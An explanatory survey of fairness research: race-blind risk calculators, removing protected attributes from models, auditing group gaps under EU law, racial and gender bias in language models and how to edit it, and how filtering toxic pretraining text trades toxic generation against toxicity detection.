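In medicine, the outcome is often less contentious. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that common diabetes calculators that ignore race underestimate the risk for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and overestimate it for white patients. Suppose doctors screen anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%, and that at a given age and weight the risk is 2% in group A, a fifth of patients, and 1% in group B. A calculator that ignores group gives all of them the average, 1.2%, so doctors screen nobody, including the patients in group A who should be tested. If group A instead made up four-fifths of patients, the average would be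 1.8%, and everyone in group B would be tested unnecessarily.

*Designing equitable algorithms* accepts that there may be good reasons to leave race out of a diagnosis, including the danger of encouraging people to think of race as biological destiny, but argues that doing so leads to worse treatment for patients in every group. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) generalise the point in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a later version of the 2018 paper. They show that rules limiting the influence of protected attributes typically produce "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning that some other policy would serve all the decision-maker's goals better.

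### When leaving the attribute out costs little

That theoretical result does not show how much a real system loses. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) measured the loss and found it very small. Several models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions about many people, which is called model multiplicity. If one of those models ignores sex and produces more equal results, a developer can choose it without giving up much accuracy.

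Reversing decisions about the people the model is least certain about has little effect on accuracy. Suppose an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying a loan. Approving the loan will be right 52% of the time and refusing it 48% of the time, so refusing instead of approving lowers accuracy for that applicant by only four percentage points. If a tenth of all applicants were this close to 50%, a lender could reverse its decisions on all of them and lose just 0.4 points of accuracy overall. If most of the reversals favoured one group, the gap in approval rates would change far more than the accuracy.

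Höltgen and Oliver also found that including the attribute can widen a gap beyond the one in the data. They concentrate on logistic regression, a common method that adds up a score from each column and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at 50%. A group's coefficient adds the same amount to each member's score, but it changes the probability most for members near 50%. An amount that raises a probability from 90% to 95% raises one of 50% to 68%. A modest average difference between two groups can therefore become a large difference at the point where a yes-or-no decision changes.

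One demonstration used census data from New York to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. A model given only education and sex predicted that 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women did. In effect, a woman needed a master's degree to be classed as a high earner, while a man needed only an associate's degree, which usually takes two years. Removing sex from the model changed the figures to 38.9% for men and 44.9% for women, who were more likely to have advanced degrees. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 69.9%.

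They then ran larger tests on two sets of US census records, each with more than a million people, and on 69,372 Swiss job seekers. They compared models with and without sex, race or citizenship, using logistic regression and decision trees. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1% and sometimes increased it. It reduced the gap between groups by 15% to 80%, and by about 20% for race in the census data.

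Höltgen and Oliver also used the Swiss records to approximate an algorithm that Austria's employment service had developed to sort job seekers by their chance of finding work. The service planned to offer expensive training only to those with a middling chance. The published version of the model lowered women's scores for being women, and lowered them further if they had care obligations, which did not lower men's scores. It placed 5% of women and 3% of men in the bottom group, which would not get the training. Officials defended the model as reflecting real chances in the labour market. After legal and political disputes, Austria had not put the system into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

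In the Swiss approximation, decision trees given each person's gender put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the bottom group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%. Removing gender barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.700 to 0.697. For this kind of decision, the officials' defence is weak, because a model without gender would have described the labour market almost as well.

These results seem to contradict the findings on defendants and diabetes patients because the researchers measured fairness differently. Höltgen and Oliver count a smaller gap in favourable decisions as an improvement, provided that accuracy holds up. By that measure, deleting sex from a risk assessment for defendants would probably count as an improvement too, because it would put more women above the threshold for detention and bring their detention rate closer to men's. Corbett-Davies and Goel judge the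 same change by who gets detained, and they find that it jails some women who pose less risk than men who are released.

To choose between the two measures, a developer has to know why the groups differ. If women earn less or wait longer for work partly because employers discriminate, a model that uses sex to predict income or employment passes on the discrimination, so narrowing the gap is an improvement. But a patient who has diabetes needs treatment whatever the cause, so a calculator that gives two groups more similar scores by underestimating one group's risk harms that group.

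The size of the loss also depends on the decision. Höltgen and Oliver mostly used a 50% threshold and counted every mistake equally, but missing a case of diabetes is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. However, they point out that lower accuracy need not make a policy less useful. In the screening example, patients just above the 1.5% line gain little from a test, so they lose little if a calculator wrongly leaves them out, though a patient far above the line would lose much more.

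Deleting the protected attribute does not always narrow the gap much. In the results from Ghili and colleagues, removing sex from the Adult Income data narrowed the gap by less than a point. One possible reason is that the records list husbands and wives as separate categories, so the model could still infer most people's sex.

Höltgen and Oliver accept that including protected attributes may do more good than harm in some health settings, and they do not recommend deleting them everywhere. They did not compare deletion with other remedies, such as changing the decision threshold. They advise developers to build one model with the attribute and one without it, where possible, and to justify any decision to use it.

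### Measuring a gap between groups

A developer who follows that advice still needs the attribute to compare the two models. The gap is the share of group A that receives a favourable decision minus the corresponding share of group B, and nobody can calculate it without knowing who belongs to each group. IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* describes this problem in Europe, where an organisation that wants to check its system for ethnic discrimination may not know its applicants' ethnicity.

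Auditors can try to infer the missing attribute. In the United States, many use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race or ethnicity from surname and address. Wrong inferences distort the result. In the earlier lending example, the true gap in approval rates was 30 points. An auditor who guesses each applicant's group from the postcode, and is right 90% of the time, will measure a gap of only 24. With real data, the auditor would not know how large the error was, and the guesses might be less accurate for some groups than for others.

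Attempts to correct a gap face the same obstacle. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) write that most methods for building fairer models require the protected attribute, and they propose one that does not. Their software looks for hidden clusters in columns likely to reflect group membership and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each cluster. It then removes from every column the part that those probabilities predict and trains the model on what is left. In tests on standard datasets, this reduced disparities with a modest loss of accuracy. The method assumes that the clusters correspond to the protected groups, which a developer without data on those groups would struggle to check.

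Even an auditor who has the protected attribute can get the wrong answer by comparing the wrong people. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes. An auditor who ignores a legitimate reason for a decision, such as an applicant's debts, may see discrimination where there is none. Adjusting for too much may hide real discrimination. For example, if a lender rejects people because of their postcode, comparing only applicants from the same postcode hides the effect. Jung's solution is to estimate how well each decision would serve the decision-maker's legitimate goal, adjust for that estimate alone, and then test how far factors missing from the records could change the result. Jung found that the traditional tests could mislead when applied to records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City.

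European law restricts the data that such an audit needs. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from processing sensitive personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, and genetic, biometric and health data (Papageorgiou, 2024, *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*). Article 9 does not cover sex or age, so a company can usually check for a gap between men and women more easily than for one between ethnic groups.

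An exception in Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 wording, allows but does not require providers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Because it covers only that purpose, the exception suits train then mask, which needs the attribute only during development, better than a calculator that asks about ethnicity at every use. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell high-risk systems there.

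A company cannot easily avoid these rules by guessing people's ethnicity instead of asking. Papageorgiou explains that the European Court of Justice treats ordinary information as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic. A surname or postcode can therefore count as sensitive when an auditor uses it to infer ethnicity, and the inferred ethnicity counts too, even if it is wrong. To rely on the exception, the company would have to show that guessing was necessary, given how intrusive and effective it is compared with using people's actual ethnicity.

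## Language models that overlook race and other group differences

Race can come up anywhere in the text a language model reads, through a plain statement, a name, a college or a dialect, so a developer can't remove it by deleting a column, as they could with a table of data. A model may still overlook race because of its post-training, an instruction in the prompt or an edit to its activations. Researchers have tested all three, and only some of these ways of overlooking race made the models fairer.

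### Post-training and ambiguous words

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after the post-training that aligns it with human values. They wrote 9,232 prompts modelled on psychological tests of stereotypes. In the explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompts, they asked it to pair up the words itself. An unbiased model would reject nearly all the explicit statements. On the implicit prompts, it would choose at random and so pair "black" with the negative word about half the time.

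Post-training cut agreement with the explicit statements from 49.6% to 8.1%, but on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The post-trained model seemed to be reading the ambiguous words as colours. The share was almost the same, 93.6%, when the researchers made clear that the words meant colours, but it fell to 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead.

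Sun and colleagues checked this inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They asked it whether a blank referred to race or colour, and replaced its activations at the blank with those it had computed for "black" and "white" in the implicit prompts. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race". The post-trained model scored 0.188, almost the same as for words labelled as colours (0.189). Names scored −0.345, so the model could represent race when the text made it plain. The base model scored −0.022, a nearly even balance between the two readings.

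They then strengthened the model's awareness of race. Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased answers on the implicit prompts from 97.3% to 71.2%. This replacement worked best in the model's early layers. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4% and also lowered explicit bias. However, when fine-tuning was applied to every layer, the model failed to give a clear answer in 16.8% of responses on related tests, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning only the early layers kept that rate to 3.7%.

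Sun and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't register race doesn't activate the safeguards it learned in post-training. The activation experiment supports this better than the fine-tuning does, because many of the fine-tuning answers discussed racial disparities and so taught the model more than the meaning of two words. The evidence also comes from two different models. Sun and colleagues measured the race-blind score and tried to strengthen awareness of race on the 8B model, which still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements and so wasn't the outwardly fair kind of model the theory is meant to explain. And if a model does represent "black" as a colour, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect old colour symbolism, but they count any association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial.

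Later studies show limits to this finding. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models to rate texts. Eighteen rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people, so a racially distinctive name does not reliably prevent stereotyping. All 19 rated the same sentence as less professional in African American Vernacular English than in Standard American English. Neither result depends on the double meaning of "black" and "white".

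Post-training can also make models respond more to race when a text states it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, gave 29 models profiles of job candidates for 177 occupations. Post-trained models, the kind employers would actually use, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty. Part of this increase arose because the base models responded little to anything in the profiles, including qualifications.

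### Recognising a relevant difference

A model that treats every group alike will sometimes be wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognise relevant differences between groups. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed, 32 took equal treatment as the standard, so they built eight new ones. Each has 1,000 questions on which a model should treat the groups differently and 1,000 on which it should treat them the same.

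Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend on facts or law. One question asks which applicants a synagogue may prefer when hiring an executive director, and the correct answer is Reform Jews over Presbyterians. The other four benchmarks are normative, meaning that the answers depend on a stated value, such as the view that assumptions are more harmful when they fit a stereotype. A reader can reject that value without disputing the descriptive results.

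Wang, Phan and colleagues use two scores. DiffAware is the percentage of the 1,000 questions with a relevant difference for which the model picks the right group. CtxtAware measures whether the model singles out a group only when it should. To calculate it, they divide the number of correct answers on those questions by that same number plus the number of times the model singles out a group on the other 1,000 questions. If a model always picks one group and is right on 900 of the questions with a relevant difference, its DiffAware is 90%, but its CtxtAware is 900/1,900, or 47%. A model that always answers "the same" has a DiffAware of zero and an undefined CtxtAware, because it never singles out a group.

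Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on existing fairness tests but rarely above 75% on the new ones. Among the ten models tested, the more capable ones scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Prompts that told models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware scores on nearly every benchmark. Given these prompts, some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered instead that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores.

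Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognize when groups should be treated differently but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They used a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether the case calls for equal or different treatment, then answers the question in light of that decision. This prompt gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of ten models and the four normative benchmarks.

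The gain may come partly from models becoming more likely to treat groups differently. In the first step, Llama 3 8B classified at least 98.9% of the questions on every benchmark as calling for different treatment, when only half did. On two of the four benchmarks, deliberately giving models the wrong first-step decision made little difference to their final answers. The two-step prompt shows that a model can score low despite having the relevant knowledge, but it doesn't yet teach models when to use that knowledge.

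### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

A developer might simply instruct a model to disregard race and sex on tasks where they should make no difference. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured how well this works by comparing a model's answers with those it gave when it was not shown this information. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied only the person's race and sex.

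Including race and sex in the prompt shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. Telling it to ignore them increased the average shift to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions reduced the average differences between groups, but they moved individual decisions further from those the model made without seeing race or sex.

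Christian and Mazor had more success when they let the model send a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself. The copy cannot use race or sex if the redaction removes every trace of them. That was possible here because only explicit descriptions and pronouns revealed race and sex in the researchers' scenarios, whereas a real résumé would contain many more clues. Even in these scenarios, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the redactions it wrote when told to ignore the information.

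An instruction to ignore a person's description can also lead a model to ignore what the person said. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from. The prompt briefly described a second participant, who also drew a chip and reported its colour. The model had to estimate how reliable this person was. An estimate of exactly one half means the report is as likely to be false as true, so it gives the model no information.

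At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave that estimate for 46% of people described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In the remaining cases, it rated Black participants as slightly more reliable than white ones (0.85 against 0.81), so an audit of only those cases would have missed the problem. Across all cases, its average estimate was 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones, while the true reliability was 0.80. The model did worse when it was instructed to treat the description as irrelevant, discarding between 63% and 93% of the reports from each group.

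The problem varied by model. Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report, and GPT-5.6 Terra discarded reports from white participants somewhat more often. Feedback worked better than instructions. Arnold and colleagues scored five model configurations on their estimates over twelve rounds and showed them whether each report had been true. By the end, the racial gap in trust had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five.

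### Equal outcomes can require more awareness

Developers can instead train a network to give groups equal results. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) did this with image classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities, for example to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive. During training, they added a penalty that grew with the square of the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They varied the strength of the penalty and used a probe to test how well the network's last layer revealed the person's sex.

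The network received photographs without sex labels, but a stronger penalty made sex easier to recover. In the attractiveness task, the probe's accuracy at predicting sex rose from about 90% to 98%. A stronger penalty was associated with a more accurate probe in 71 of 72 pairings of a task with an attribute to equalise.

A network can close a gap between groups by predicting each person's group and adjusting the score accordingly. Lohaus and colleagues closely reproduced the penalised network's decisions with the formula *f*(*x*) + *a*₁*g*(*x*) + *a*₂, where *f* is an ordinary attractiveness score, *g* predicts sex, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are constants. In the most equalised network, replacing *g* with a typical value for the other sex changed about 30% of decisions, while retraining the network from a different random start changed about 7%.

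The result matters for US employers because a 1991 amendment to civil rights law forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network can in effect apply such cutoffs even if it isn't given a person's race or sex when it makes a decision. They did not expect their findings to apply to fairness methods that train the network's internal representation to contain no information about the group.

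### Removing race and gender from a model's activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, aimed to stop race and gender from influencing hiring decisions at all. They asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in details that signalled race or gender. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Adding a real company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction that only the top 10% should pass, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 15 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

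Hiding names did not solve the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymised résumés, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The alumni group was another redundant encoding of race, and no list of forbidden columns would have removed it.

To remove race inside the model, Karvonen and Marks first averaged its activations over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction *u* of length one. The position of any activation *v* along that direction is the dot product *v*·*u*. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the edited activation is:

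*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

The edit gives every activation the same position, *b*, along the race direction and leaves it otherwise unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every token. The edit resembles train then mask, which also lets a model learn from the attribute and then gives everyone the same value. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below one.

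The edit probably succeeded where hiding names failed because different clues affect the same internal representation. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using invented scenarios that identified people's race and gender, but the edit also reduced the bias caused by colleges. A developer therefore doesn't have to list every clue in advance. However, a direction derived from race would be unlikely to remove a preference based only on a college's prestige or region.

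However, the edited model may still represent race. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) studied a model that turns images of faces into numerical summaries. Removing one direction from these summaries left a probe's accuracy at identifying race unchanged at 71%. Removing ten reduced it to 19%, close to the 14% expected from guessing, but also cut accuracy on gender from 95% to 68%. If language models store race in a similar way, removing one direction helps only with decisions that depend on that direction. Checking a model's decisions may not reveal what remains. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that race, gender and social class affected models' internal estimates of a user's expertise even when the models' answers showed no disparity.

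Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent inside a model, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced it by removing race. Both results make sense if post-training teaches models to respond favourably to Black people once they recognise race. Recognising race would then counteract a negative stereotype in a word-pairing task, but would favour the Black candidate when two résumés are otherwise identical. The hiring results of Wang, Shen and Thaler fit this explanation, though none of these researchers tested both tasks and both interventions on the same model.

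The hiring bias may also be changing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models and found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. An edit designed to correct bias in one model may therefore be unnecessary in its successor.

### Where removal would do harm

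Removing race and gender suits a decision about whom to interview, because the right answer doesn't depend on the candidate's group. It would be a poor choice for a model that estimates diabetes risk, or for one that advises on employment law, where an employer may have to exempt a hijab from a headwear ban but not a baseball cap.

Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, to test for side effects. Scores fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in a third and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B. MMLU does not measure difference awareness, so these small losses don't show whether an edited model could still answer the questions about the synagogue or the hijab.

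The edit also sometimes changed hiring standards. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But the largest gap they report is 15 points, and raising the acceptance rate of one of two equally large groups by that much would raise the overall rate by only 7.5 points. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed something else too.

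*DSO* (2025) measured a larger loss in a model that interprets images and text. To stop the model from relying on gender stereotypes about occupations, the study used steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. At full strength, steering nearly eliminated the stereotypes but reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on cases with a clear correct answer. Milder steering reduced bias without reducing accuracy.

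Engineers may be able to remove a stereotype from a model and leave its knowledge of the group intact. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) reduced Gemma-2-9B's stereotypes about race, gender and professions by switching off some of its internal features, without making it worse at recognising the group a name suggested. But on questions about education, switching off features chosen by the same method increased bias, so developers would have to test such edits on each task.

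## Detecting toxic text and generating it

Removing toxic pages before pretraining gives developers less control over what a model loses than editing a trained model does, because the same page can help a model both recognise abuse and write it. In the main experiment on this question, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models much less likely to generate it but somewhat worse at detecting it.

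### How the experiment worked

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the age, quality, sources and toxicity of the training text, one at a time. For the toxicity tests, they started from the web pages in C4 and from the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, Wikipedia, court filings and computer code.

They removed from each collection every document that the Perspective classifier scored above 0.95, and trained a model on the rest. They did the same with thresholds of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and with the "bad words" list that C4's makers originally used. They also built an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents in C4, those scoring below 0.06. This left 92% of the collection, so the share of toxic documents was about 8% larger than before.

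To test detection, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on three datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies. DynaHate contains hate speech, such as dehumanising language, in examples meant to mislead a classifier, and they used the test sets from its third and fourth rounds. ToxiGen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups. They scored the models by AUC, here the percentage of pairs of one toxic and one harmless text in which a model ranks the toxic text higher.

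The researchers tested generation without any fine-tuning. Most of the prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of 100,000 openings for a model to continue. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and the researchers measured how often at least one of them scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They measured this separately for toxic and harmless openings. For another set of prompts, which mentioned gender, race or religion, they measured the average share of continuations that were toxic.

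The detection and generation figures in the table are average percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered collection. Longpre and colleagues tried the inverse toxicity filter only on C4.

| Documents removed | C4 kept | C4 detection | C4 generation | Pile kept | Pile detection | Pile generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (inverse) | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | – | – | – |
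| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | 99.1% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | 97.4% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Containing a listed word | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |

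### What the filters changed

Stricter filters reduced models' ability to detect toxic text, but they reduced toxic generation far more. With a threshold of 0.5 on C4, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 84.6% to 65.2% for toxic openings and from 41.8% to 30.0% for harmless ones. Detection declined by only 1.8%.

Forum moderators, who care about mistakes, would see a larger loss than that percentage suggests. On average across the four detection tests, the model trained on unfiltered C4 ranked a toxic text below a harmless one in 11.1% of pairs. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 raised this to 12.7%, about a seventh more errors, and filtering at 0.3 raised it to 15.7%, two-fifths more.

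Most of the loss at the strictest threshold came from DynaHate. The C4 model's score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while its score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The same threshold kept a similar share of the Pile, but the Pile model's score on the fourth round fell much less, from 84.1 to 81.3. The largest detection loss in the table therefore depends heavily on one model's performance on one dataset. The smaller losses are more convincing because they appear in both collections and grow each time the filter gets stricter.

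The word list was a less efficient filter than the classifier. On the Pile, it removed 29% of the data and had about the same effect on both abilities as the classifier did by removing 19%.

Even with the strictest filter on C4, the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for 55.0% of toxic openings and 19.8% of harmless ones. One reason is that text scoring below 0.3 can still contain some abuse. But *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, suggests that a stricter filter would not necessarily solve the problem. The researchers trained a generator on 1.5 million web images from which a safety classifier had removed everything it judged unsafe, and 23.1% of its output was still unsafe. They attribute this mainly to the model's ability to combine elements of individually safe images. A language model can likewise assemble an insult from words it has read in harmless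 sentences, which is a problem for the premise that the remaining data cannot supply what the developer removed.

The inverse filter had the opposite effect to the others. The model trained with it scored highest on all four detection tests among the C4 models in the table, but toxic generation rose by 15.6%. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to developers whose models need to handle toxic text. They also suggest that pretraining should prioritise detection, because developers can curb toxic generation later by other means, such as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions.

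### Books, web pages and general ability

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, one at a time. Removing books lowered detection by 1.3% and toxic generation by 6.2%, although books made up only about 7% of the data. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, lowered them by 1.5% and 5.2%, respectively. Removing Common Crawl, a general collection of web pages that made up more than a quarter of the Pile, lowered detection by 1.9% and generation by 2.1%.

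The classifier gave books a toxicity score about 3.5 times the Pile's average. They contain strong language and erotic scenes. The fall in toxic generation is uncertain, however. Much of it came from the prompts about gender, race and religion. The share of toxic continuations for those prompts fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, but the margins of error on the two figures overlap.

Toxicity filters also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the C4 models to answer questions and tested them on datasets covering subjects from biomedicine to common sense. The lightest filter barely changed the average score (+0.2 points), but a threshold of 0.5 lowered it by 2.0 points and a threshold of 0.3, which kept 61% of the data, lowered it by 2.7. The losses were largest on questions based on web pages (4.4 points) and Wikipedia (3.8), and smallest on academic ones (0.3). The inverse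 filter raised the average by 1.7 points.

### Why fine-tuning did not repair detection

Longpre and colleagues measured the loss in detection but did not test its cause. The way models learn suggests an explanation. Suppose members of a forum use an innocent-sounding word as code for an ethnic group. A model trained to predict the next word in their threads learns which insults and accusations tend to follow the code word. When a developer later fine-tunes the model to detect hate speech, it can use those associations. If a filter removed the threads, the model has to learn the code from the fine-tuning examples, which may not include it.

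Fine-tuning is also far shorter than pretraining. By the settings that Longpre and colleagues report, pretraining covered about 185 billion tokens, while fine-tuning for detection covered at most 164 million, less than a thousandth as many, including repeated passes over the same examples. That seems to be enough to teach a model which texts count as toxic, but not all the ways people abuse each other. The results on DynaHate fit this account, since people wrote its examples to mislead models, so a model can't rely on obvious insults.

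A separate part of the experiment gives this some support. The researchers pretrained models on web pages collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, fine-tuned them on tasks such as identifying a news article's source, and tested them on texts from different years. Performance fell by about 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test text. It still fell when the fine-tuning examples came from the same years as the test text, so fine-tuning did not make up for missing pretraining text on subjects unrelated to abuse.

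Detection might suffer more in a model that hasn't had this fine-tuning. Many companies describe their rules in a prompt and ask a general-purpose model to apply them. Longpre and colleagues did not test models this way, though they suspected the results would be similar. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) provides some related evidence from inside models. Probes identified toxicity better in a model when one-quarter of its training data was posts from the abusive forum 4chan.

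### Other explanations for the results

Filtering also makes the training collection smaller, so the loss in detection could come from having less text. Longpre and colleagues raise this possibility for the question-answering results. They trained every model for the same number of steps, so models with smaller collections were trained on the same amount of text overall, but that text was less varied and probably repeated more often.

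Other results from the same experiment suggest that the loss in detection had more to do with the content of the removed text than with its amount. The experiment included a quality filter that kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books. Its strictest version removed 54% of C4, more than any toxicity filter did, yet detection improved by 1.8%. In the Pile, removing computer code cut the data by 19% and improved detection by 0.2%, while removing the much smaller collection of books made detection worse.

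The smaller size of the filtered collection is a better explanation for the loss in general ability. Longpre and colleagues did not test this by training a model on a collection with documents removed at random. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a similar test on small models trained on a small collection, in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly harmed general performance, and removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed it just as much, but only the removal of toxic sentences greatly reduced bias. The study did not measure toxicity detection.

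The inverse filter's results may partly reflect text quality. Highly toxic documents in C4 and the Pile tended to score higher for quality than documents with little toxicity, partly because of books, so removing the least toxic pages may have removed a lot of poor writing. The results resemble those of a moderate quality filter, which improved detection by 1.1% and increased toxic generation by 10.4%. Making toxic documents only 8% more common also seems unlikely to increase toxic generation by 15.6% by itself. The inverse filter's success is therefore weaker evidence for the value of toxic text than the losses from ordinary filters. Those losses may also partly reflect the removal of well-written books, though the quality and toxicity classifiers measure different things.

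Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. They list two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and on Social Bias Frames these differ by 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1), almost as much as the inverse filter's gain on that dataset. But the differences between the two sets largely cancel out across the four detection tests, and the inverse filter's average advantage is about 1.5% over either set. Chance is also unlikely to explain why detection fell further at every stricter threshold in both collections.

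The results for toxic generation have a different weakness. Perspective's scores determined both which documents were removed and which of the models' continuations counted as toxic. If Perspective gives low scores to sarcastic or coded hostility, such text stays in the training data, and the test doesn't count the model's imitations of it as toxic. Perspective also labels some neutral text as toxic. The 52% fall at the strictest threshold is therefore a fall in what Perspective labels as toxic. The detection results don't have this problem because the three detection datasets have their own labels and definitions of toxicity.

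The published version of the study mentions that other researchers can't easily check its figures, because Perspective is a commercial service whose behaviour can change without notice and Longpre and colleagues could not release their models or code. The models are also small and old. By comparison, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited three current guardrails, models that screen text for harmful content, with 8 billion parameters each. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment at that size. A larger model might learn to recognise abuse from the few examples a filter misses, which would reduce the loss from filtering, but it might also learn more from toxic text left in the training data.

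Developers also now change models much more after pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that Beam's developers combined their filter with safety post-training. They trained one copy of the model mainly for capability and another for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both. The pretraining filter may therefore contribute little to a released model's low rate of toxic generation, while any harm it did to the model's ability to detect toxic text could remain.

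### Disabling harmful generation in a trained model

The filtering experiments suggest that detection and generation depend on the same training text, but they don't show that a trained model uses the same parameters for both. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, using models already trained on the full data. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers and to ordinary tasks, then disabled the parameters that mattered for the harmful answers but not for the ordinary tasks.

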